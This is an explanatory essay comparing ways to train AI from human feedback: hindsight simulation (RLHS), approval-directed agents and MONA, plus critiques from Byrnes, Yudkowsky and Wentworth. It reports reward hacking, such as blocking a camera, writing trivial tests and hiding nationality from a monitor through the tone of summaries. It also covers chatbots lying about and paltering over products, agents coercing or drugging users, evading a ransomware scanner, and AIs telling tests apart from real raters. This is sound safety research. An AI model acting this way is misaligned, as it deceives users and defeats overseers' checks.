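Suppose an expert predicts that cakes from three recipes will score 6, 7 and 4 out of 10, but the people who eat them give 6, 7 and 9. An agent that trains on the predictions will settle on the second recipe. If it tries the third, it will learn from the low prediction to avoid it. More training doesn't help, because the expert never tastes the third cake, so never corrects the prediction. An agent that trains on the eaters' reports will find the third recipe. Silver and Sutton call this limit "an impenetrable ceiling", because an agent can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

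They illustrate the point with the history of physics. An agent trained 300 years ago to match experts' reasoning would have treated physical problems in Newtonian terms, and one trained 1,000 years ago would have reasoned theistically. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, and an agent that learned only to please the experts of its day would have had no reason to do so.

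Silver and Sutton take their positive evidence from games and mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. In both domains, fixed rules decide whether the agent has succeeded. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier agents of this kind did not extend to open-ended problems, where the rewards seem many and ill-defined. The examples show that an agent can learn things no expert knows from consequences, but not how to decide which consequences matter in a task such as planning someone's diet.

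The limit that human raters place on an agent may also be higher than it sounds. Like Leike's football spectators, raters can reward a strategy they would never have thought of. The agent stops improving only where raters can no longer tell a better proposal from a worse one, and how soon that happens depends on the task. Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't apply to the simulated backflip of 2017, because people rated the jump after watching it. It is strongest for the cases they choose, such as health advice and proposed experiments, whose merits become clear only later.

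### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton list many grounded signals, including exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels, heart rate and "likes". Each is a proxy, and an agent that pursued only one would not be much use as a general assistant. They therefore sketch a two-level scheme.

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network acts as the reward function. It takes in the agent's dealings with the user and with the world, and returns a single number. For the fitness goal, this number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
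3. The agent learns by trial and error how to raise that number.
4. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the reward function.

A simple version of the fitness reward could be

reward = a × hours of sleep + b × thousands of steps − c × resting heart rate

where a, b and c are weights. At the lower level, the agent treats the weights as fixed and looks for the advice that earns the most reward. At the upper level, a second process looks for the weights that leave the user most satisfied. If the agent fills the user's evenings with long walks and the user reports being exhausted, the second process can lower b and raise a.

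Unlike the usual reward model in RLHF, the fitness reward scores measurements of what happened, and the user corrects it after living with the results. The scheme also needs few human judgements. A wearable device can supply measurements all day, so one satisfaction report a month could guide a lot of learning. But Silver and Sutton present the scheme as one approach that may work and report no experiment with it.

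### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement-learning agents good motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely route to powerful AI. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a powerful agent could game the reward Silver and Sutton propose at both levels.

At the lower level, an agent rewarded for steps on a tracker could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. An agent rewarded for the user's hours of sleep could drug the user. An agent meant to teach someone Spanish could bribe the examiner. At the upper level, where the user's satisfaction counts, the agent could force the user to give positive feedback. If the reward depends on signs of distress, the agent could alter people so that they show fewer.

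Silver had addressed a similar worry in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being would notice people's distress as soon as it made too many paperclips, and would switch to a different combination of signals. Silver added that nobody has the answers yet and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

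Byrnes doubts that adjusting the reward function through user feedback helps. Suppose the function weighs 100 measured signals, and the user adjusts the weights by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. If every possible set of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, no method of choosing among them would help. Byrnes calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". In a footnote, Silver and Sutton mention that one could also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the measured signals as a means to it. Byrnes answers that the agent could then earn more reward by forcing the user to give good feedback or by modifying the user.

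The two-level scheme lets users correct such failures. The user whose tracker is on a paint shaker will not get fitter, and can complain. The complaint reduces the weight on steps, whereas an agent with a fixed reward for steps would keep shaking the tracker. This works if the user notices the problem, suffers no lasting harm and can still report it honestly. Silver and Sutton describe nothing that would stop the agent from interfering with the report.

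How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app with badly chosen weights gives poor advice, and its owner can change the weights. Byrnes agrees that correction works for present systems. Developers already train an agent, observe its behaviour, switch it off and edit the reward, and Byrnes expects this routine to keep producing impressive results for some time. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to foresee the correction and work around it, for instance by hiding its actions. The claim that every set of weights is bad is plausible only for such agents, and the scheme does not yet include a solution for them.

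Byrnes also describes a timing problem that affects every form of judgement after the fact. An agent that plans ahead chooses between plans with its learned value function, because the reward arrives only after it has carried out a plan. If the value function overrates a plan, the reward will normally correct it for next time. But some plans, such as copying the agent to another computer or rewriting its reward function, leave no later chance to use the correction. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse a highly addictive drug. The drug would produce a very large reward in the brain, but these people foresee addiction and never take it, so the reward never changes what they want.

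### Foresight value and hindsight value

Even a weak AI system can corrupt a person's forecast. A shopping assistant, for example, can get a better rating by making its customer too optimistic about a purchase. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analyse this problem and test a remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

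Their model has two phases. A person first talks to the AI, and then acts on what they have heard. The person's utility is the sum of the rewards in the second phase,

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The utility that a person can expect depends on two things at the end of the conversation. One is the state of the world, s, which includes what the products on sale can really do. The other is the person's state of mind, z, which determines what they will buy. Liang and colleagues write the expected utility as EU(s, z) and define

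foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the person's own beliefs

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the AI's world model

A world model predicts what will happen, and Liang and colleagues use a language model for this. Both definitions include the person's state of mind because a misled customer really does buy the wrong product. The foresight value scores that purchase using the customer's beliefs, which the AI has just influenced. The hindsight value instead uses the world model's prediction, which the AI's words can't affect as long as the conversation isn't part of the world model's input.

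A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the cheapest model doesn't mention its resolution. Suppose 30% of such televisions have 8K, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, buying has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the customer doesn't buy and gets 0. If the chatbot asserts that the television has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the customer expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and buys. Ratings based on that expectation are 0.9 higher for the unfounded claim than for the honest answer. If the evaluator instead sees an outcome drawn from the world model, the same purchase scores −0.4 on average, below the honest answer's 0.

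The chatbot gains nothing by being more emphatic, because the world model's estimate stays at 30%. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the world model is inaccurate. If it put the chance at 40%, the purchase would score −0.2 and honesty would still score higher. Accuracy still matters, though, because at 60% the purchase would score +0.2, and training would reward the false answer that led to it. The world model's independence stops the chatbot from earning reward by inflating the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. In practice the evaluator also reads the conversation before giving a rating, so a charming chatbot could still gain a little. Critics who would rather judge plans in advance add that simulated outcomes are another thing an AI can game.

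Liang and colleagues also work out how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. The rest can change the difference in utility between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is 9 when the evaluator sees no later steps, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 1.1 when the evaluator sees 20 later steps and to 0.05 with 50. If γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the possible error starts at 99 and is still about 36 after 100 steps. The guarantee is therefore strong only where consequences arrive quickly. It also depends on the evaluator seeing everything relevant in those N steps and weighing it consistently.

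### Training a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise customers in an online shop. In each scenario the shop offers three versions of a product such as a laptop or a refrigerator, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the features, some of which the listing leaves unspecified, so the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement and in some scenarios also wants the lowest price.

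True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, true utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one scenario, the customer needed 8K resolution at the lowest price. The utilities below assume that television B lacks 8K.

| Choice | Price | What the chatbot knows | Utility |
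|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | Has 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Resolution not specified | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | Has 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest option, and the customer chose B. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small language models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the evaluator. It read conversations from two shops, decided what to buy and judged which shop had given the better service. For RLHS, it also simulated the outcome, which showed the evaluator whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons as training data for each type of task. They trained some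 chatbots with PPO, which uses a reward model, and others with DPO, which does not.

| Training of Llama-2-7b | Average rating, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

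An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, and that customers would on average have done much better to buy nothing. Yet the evaluator gave most of these conversations the top mark. The rating scale reserved that mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but an evaluator who couldn't see the features could not check accuracy. As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose and true utility fell. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

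In the last row of the table, a weaker simulator still made the utility positive, which supports the theory. Hindsight training also helped outside the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8b's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the shop, and 0.50 after RLHS.

A utility of 0.18 is still far below 1, and one of the failures shows a reason. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two were known to qualify, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the first and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, and never learned about the cheaper one. The simulated outcome had covered only the product the customer bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, so an evaluator would have seen that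 the requirement was met but not that the customer could have paid less. Ratings matched true utility more closely when the evaluator saw the details of all three options, which they call oracle hindsight.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group looked more closely at the false answers. They asked Llama-3-8b about one feature of the cheapest product in each scenario and counted how often it asserted that the product had the feature.

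| What the chatbot had been told | Asserted the feature before training | Asserted it after training on immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question. After training, its assertions followed these beliefs much less closely. They conclude that the model had become indifferent to reporting the facts more than it had become confused about the products. Better knowledge would not have solved the problem, because training had rewarded the model for disregarding information it already had.

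The most harmful habit after training was paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, for example when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. An answer that paltered lowered the customer's utility by about 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. An evaluator who checks such an answer line by line may find nothing false in it, but someone who bought the product because of it will find out that it doesn't do what they needed. This is a good argument for asking buyers to judge the answer after they have used the product.

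### The study with 200 people

All the training feedback in these experiments came from a language model simulating a human evaluator, so Liang and colleagues checked whether its choices matched people's. They had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. A model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of matching it in all ten.

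They also tested the finished chatbots on people. They recruited 200 participants online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. They had trained one version with DPO on immediate feedback and the other with DPO on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price. They chose whether to buy and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

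| Average result | RLHF (immediate feedback) | RLHS (hindsight) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at the end of the conversation. A developer who looked only at those ratings might have released the RLHF chatbot, which left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. After buyers learned what they had bought, the RLHF chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's hardly changed. Non-buyers learned nothing new, so the fall presumably comes from buyers alone. Liang and colleagues also found that people's immediate ratings were positively correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot, but found no significant correlation for the RLHF chatbot.

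The study is strong evidence that an evaluator's forecast can be badly wrong in a way that training makes worse, and that knowing the outcome largely corrects the error. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks. The researchers could measure true utility because they had written the rule for it and told participants what to want, which nobody can do for the tasks that make human ratings necessary. The outcome was also a single fact about a product, which a program could look up in a table and buyers learned within minutes.

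Advice about changing careers is different because its results depend on a long series of later decisions, by the user and by other people, and two users may value the same result differently. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long-term cause and effect. They suggest simulations that adapt to each user and unfold over time, but did not test any. The bound on missed consequences supports this concern, because it shrinks slowly when distant effects matter.

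### When people misjudge the consequences

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about hindsight outside the laboratory. It used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. As in the shop, people's approval at the time was a poor guide to whether the exchange served them well.

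Sharma and colleagues also found users who came back and described what happened next. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A rating after the reply would have taught the AI a better lesson than a thumbs-up before sending, which would have encouraged the help that these users came to regret.

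In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false ideas that the AI had confirmed. Some lost money, damaged their relationships or became isolated. Most went on believing and expressed no regret, though the method can only detect regret that users mention in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. The contrast with the first group still makes sense, because an angry reply from a former partner is hard to mistake for success, while someone who believes in a conspiracy can take each new misfortune as further proof of it.

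This is a problem for the theory behind RLHS, which protects the prediction of the outcome from the AI's influence but relies on the evaluator to interpret that outcome correctly. If the conversation has changed how a user interprets events, the AI's words still affect the rating, however long the user waits. The satisfaction reports in Silver and Sutton's scheme have the same weakness. An evaluator who took no part in the conversation might recognise the losses, but would need to know what the user cared about before the conversation.

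## The view that people should judge plans in advance, not results

An agent rewarded for results gains from anything that makes those results look better, including deceiving a user or faking a measurement. Some researchers would remove this incentive by having people judge each action before it has any results. Silver and Sutton want to abandon this foresight feedback because an agent trained on it can't learn anything its raters undervalue. Supporters of advance judgement accept that limit and think much of the safety comes from it.

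### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the paper on the 2017 experiments, proposed such an agent in 2014. His essay, which survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

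In the robot hand example, evaluators rated what the camera showed, so the hand got high ratings by blocking the camera's view and only seeming to hold the object. If Hugh judged the plan in advance, he would instead consider whether moving the hand to that spot is a good way to pick up the object. He might not foresee the trick, but then he would have no reason to rate the move highly.

Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, because Arthur predicts what he would say. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants. He can also judge much smaller choices than people normally would. In chess, he might rate Arthur's decisions about which lines of play to explore, and a system built from billions of such choices could be much smarter than Hugh. But the quality of any single decision can't exceed "the minimum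 of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

The scale Hugh uses matters too. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

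Christiano expects mistakes in this scheme to be mild. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly and somebody will notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. This argument is convincing if Hugh is careless, but less so if he has a consistent blind spot, because he may give the highest rating to an action he misunderstands. Christiano proposes that Arthur also choose its internal steps by approval, so that it never looks for Hugh's mistakes. Christiano considered it an open question whether anyone could build a capable agent this way.

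### How MONA works

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because training optimizes only for the short term while the overseer considers longer-term effects when approving actions.

The method targets one kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. A chatbot that flatters its user can do this in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, such as disabling an alarm and then doing what the alarm was meant to detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses each action to maximise

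reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term, so that training maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval

where the approval is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training proceeds as follows.

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a reply or planning an experiment.
2. The overseer examines the step, without seeing what it leads to, and forecasts how useful it will be.
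3. Training makes the step more likely if its immediate reward and the forecast are high.
4. The agent takes its next step, which training treats as a separate task. None of the reward from this step counts towards the earlier one.

One of the test environments is a small game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera points at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box falling in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. An honest route of 6 moves would earn 0.94 points, while a dishonest route of 16 moves would earn 1.84.

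Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the move that blocked the camera some of the credit for the second box. Under MONA, that move's reward is −0.01 plus the overseer's rating of it. An overseer who doesn't understand the trick sees a box going to the wrong place and forecasts little benefit. MONA therefore discourages the trick as long as the overseer sees no good reason for the move, even if they don't detect the cheating.

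Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but not for later steps. It can therefore still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. It might also cheat by accident, or because of a tendency it acquired in other training.

### Three experiments

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The setup imitates work in which developers depend on an AI to help define success.

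Both training methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the tests credit for the program's later success. After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was given a sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the input list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

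David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed this result with Daniel Filan in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP. Filan pointed out that an easy test is still a correct one, so it wasn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests too. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, as a human would, and that MONA at least doesn't push the agent towards easy ones. The good result therefore depended partly on the model's existing tendencies and the scorer's unstated preferences. An agent could also cheat within the second step by writing a program that just listed the expected answers, which the length penalty discouraged but MONA did not.

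In the second experiment, the model handled invented loan applications. It summarised each application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on income and expenses could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

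The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 even though the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply, so nationality must have affected its decisions. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a 38-year-old teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent summarised her application favourably when she was Welsh, but stressed that she had "very little disposable income" when the researchers made her English. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

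The ordinary agent hid the information even without the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this affected what it tried during training.

In the third experiment, the game with the camera, the researchers varied how many moves ahead the agent optimised. The overseer's forecasts came from a program that had worked out the best honest way to play. Agents that optimised one move at a time played honestly, and cheating became more common as the number of moves increased. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, one-move agents played less reliably, but optimising a few moves further ahead restored good performance without cheating. In another test, an agent that had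 started out cheating every time stopped cheating after MONA training.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) examines what happens when the overseer has to learn to forecast. Heath, an independent researcher, trained two simple classifiers, one to predict honest play and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the overseer's approval.

| Training | Agent cheated | Agent played as intended |
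|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned forecasts (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm its published result but do not repeat the experiment. In the third row, the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might become competent or start to cheat. The second classifier also needed examples of cheating to learn from, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the cheating.

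### Do people forecast when they rate?

These experiments used no human overseers. For MONA to work with them, people must judge how useful a step will be, and research by Knox and colleagues suggests that many do so naturally. In their grid-world game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, the sum of the rewards inside a clip.

All of an agent's available actions start from the same situation, so the action with the lowest regret is the one with the highest reward + V*(next), where V*(next) is the value of the next situation under an ideal policy. MONA maximises this sum when the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it then finds the best possible policy.

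If people rate by partial return instead, MONA can fail completely. In a task that deducts one point per step, a step towards the goal and a step away from it get the same rating, so an agent that optimises one step at a time learns nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning could still learn from these ratings, because a shorter route loses fewer points over a whole attempt.

Developers therefore have to match the question they ask raters to the training method. The instruction Christiano's contractors received in 2017, to judge only what they saw in the clip, would be wrong for MONA. The Enduro raters, who rewarded progress towards passing a car, gave feedback closer to what MONA requires. But this evidence comes from simple games in which people can easily see what a good move would lead to. When judging one step of a long research project, people may be just as inclined to forecast but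 much worse at it.

### Should the overseer see a simulated outcome?

RLHS shows people a simulation of what a step would lead to, which can help them forecast. Farquhar and colleagues warn that approval must not depend on simulated outcomes. If the overseer rates a simulated result, a step that sets up a later trick gets credit for the trick's success, which again rewards multi-step cheating.

The loan application experiment demonstrated this. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of Gemini made the decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Because the copy was frozen, it couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent. The agent still learned to convey nationality through tone, and the copy responded to that tone without being trained to.

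Liang and colleagues defend simulation by arguing that the chatbot's words can't affect the world model's prediction. This was true in the shop when the simulator had to determine whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan experiment, however, the simulator took the agent's summary as input, so the agent could change the simulated decision by rewording the summary. Hindsight simulation is therefore well protected against manipulation when the trained system can't influence the facts that decide the outcome, but it loses that protection when the system can change what the simulator shows without doing better work.

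Omissions from the simulated outcome also matter. The score in the loan experiment depended on whether the decision was "correct", not on how the agent had reached it. The problem was milder in the shop, when the simulated outcome left out the cheaper dishwasher.

Many valuable tasks are more like the loan experiment than the question about the television. A business plan works by changing what staff, customers and competitors do, so a simulator can't predict the plan's results without taking the plan as an input. Once the plan is an input, a capable planner can choose one that exploits the simulator's mistakes.

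Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways for an overseer to arrive at a rating, which the table lists in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The forecast may be wrong |
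| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that cheating produces it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score | The step may nudge the overseer into completing a trick without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the score | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
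| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and uses the score | Gives the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. RLHS is closest to the fourth, since a simulated customer completes the purchase. Christiano's essay on Arbital was less strict and let the imagined Hugh use hindsight, among other resources.

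A human overseer can make the same mistake without a simulator, just by imagining the outcome. Filan asked Lindner about an objection Richard Ngo had raised in 2020, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer approves because they imagine the finished book and expect to like it. The overseer doesn't realise that they would like it because it is effective propaganda. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could earn the highest approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it because the early steps would usually look odd or useless.

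Filan replied with a case in which training would find it. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and more generous with their ratings. If the overseer foresees giving a thumbs-up later and counts this in the chemical's favour now, each slightly stronger version will earn more approval. Lindner couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely. An overseer will reward the chemical only if they can predict the good rating without understanding the reason for it. A prediction market can put an overseer in this position, because its price shows how well a plan is likely to score but not why.

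Advance judgement has a serious weakness of its own, which hindsight can correct. The chatbot's false claim about the television was single-step reward hacking, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does nothing to prevent this. They would rely instead on methods that help people check individual answers, and they think MONA combined with such methods will be safer than hindsight for future systems that surpass human ability. The results from the shop show that much would then depend on those methods.

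### The cost of ruling out surprises

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. The move, known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, for a MONA agent to learn the move, because no overseer would have predicted its value.

They defend this tradeoff by pointing out that Go is unusual because its rules define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins must be good. Where the reward is imperfect, a strange strategy that scores well may be a real discovery or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people can't always tell which. MONA gives up the discoveries to avoid the exploits. This was worthwhile in the programming experiment, where the MONA agents received less measured reward but wrote better programs.

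MONA can also do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would finish the task after each possible step, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert usually starts a job in a way that leads to a result worth 5, but could get 8 from an unfamiliar start. An agent that imitates the expert gets 5, while a MONA agent chooses the unfamiliar start. But the MONA agent will reject a third start that would be worth 10 to an agent with skills the expert lacks if the expert could get only 3 from it.

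How much this loses depends on how often people can recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Lindner told Filan that judging a student's research proposal is far easier than thinking of one, and he expects MONA to produce research assistants that are better than their supervisors. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that Move 37 is a good example of the loss. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators began to see its point. Some of the openings that Go programs have discovered are harder to appreciate, because their merit appears only about ten moves later. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's forecasts and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

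In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expect this to change as agents improve. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers it can email ransomware, but a scanner catches it. If developers use the scanner's verdict as a training signal, an ordinary agent may learn to compress the ransomware so the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the ransomware doesn't look useful to the overseer.

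Developers can reduce this drawback by choosing larger steps. Lindner regards ordinary RLHF as almost a form of MONA, since each answer is a single step. For a longer task, the overseer might check after an hour whether the agent has a good approach instead of waiting a day for the result. A larger step gives the agent more room to find something new, but also to cheat before anyone checks. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, and Lindner adds that it should be too small for the agent to do irreversible harm. For a system far more capable than people, that step might be very short, and the researchers don't know how short.

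## The view that human judgement fails as an objective when optimised hard

Training maximises a human rating whether people rate described results, wait for the consequences or approve plans in advance. Some researchers expect any such objective to fail once a strong enough optimiser pursues it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings will learn these errors too, and a system that maximises the predicted ratings will seek out the cases where the errors raise the score most.

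### Errors that follow a pattern

Random mistakes do little lasting harm. If each evaluator has a one in three chance of accidentally picking the worse of two answers, most evaluators still pick the better one, and more ratings make this clearer. But if a made-up statistic leads two evaluators in three to pick the worse answer, more ratings only reinforce the reward model's high scores for made-up statistics. A reward model that predicts the ratings more accurately doesn't help, because it also reproduces the evaluators' mistakes.

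In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defended this argument to Eli Tyre. Tyre accepted that ratings would be wrong in places, but didn't see why that would do more than lose some value in those places. Wentworth agreed that small errors would be safe if the ratings were roughly right everywhere. He saw the danger in outcomes that people rate far too highly, because a search for high ratings will find them.

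Wentworth thinks everyday life shows how poor a guide ratings can be. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it. An agent that planned days out and learned from ratings given the next morning would have little reason to shorten the queues. As Wentworth recalls the research, people also make errors when forecasting their happiness, underestimating how much a long commute will affect it and overestimating the lasting effect of a crippling injury.

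With much stronger optimisation, Wentworth expects an AI to manipulate the rating process. It might perfect whatever the raters' cameras show and neglect the rest of the world, or lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objected that developers would penalise such behaviour in simulated tests, and that the AI might learn from this not to violate people's bodies. Wentworth answered that an AI with a detailed understanding of its training could tell simulated people from the real raters. If it cared only about its ratings, it would pass the test because the real raters would give it a bad score for seizing simulated people, but it would still be dangerous afterwards because seizing the real raters would earn it a good score.

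This scenario requires training to produce an AI that cares about nothing except ratings. Tyre thought that simpler motives learned early, such as not hurting people, might survive. Yudkowsky made a narrower claim about the objective, that anything which does maximise human ratings will find the outcomes that people overrate. Soares relied on this claim in replying to Barnett.

### Choosing the best of ever more plans

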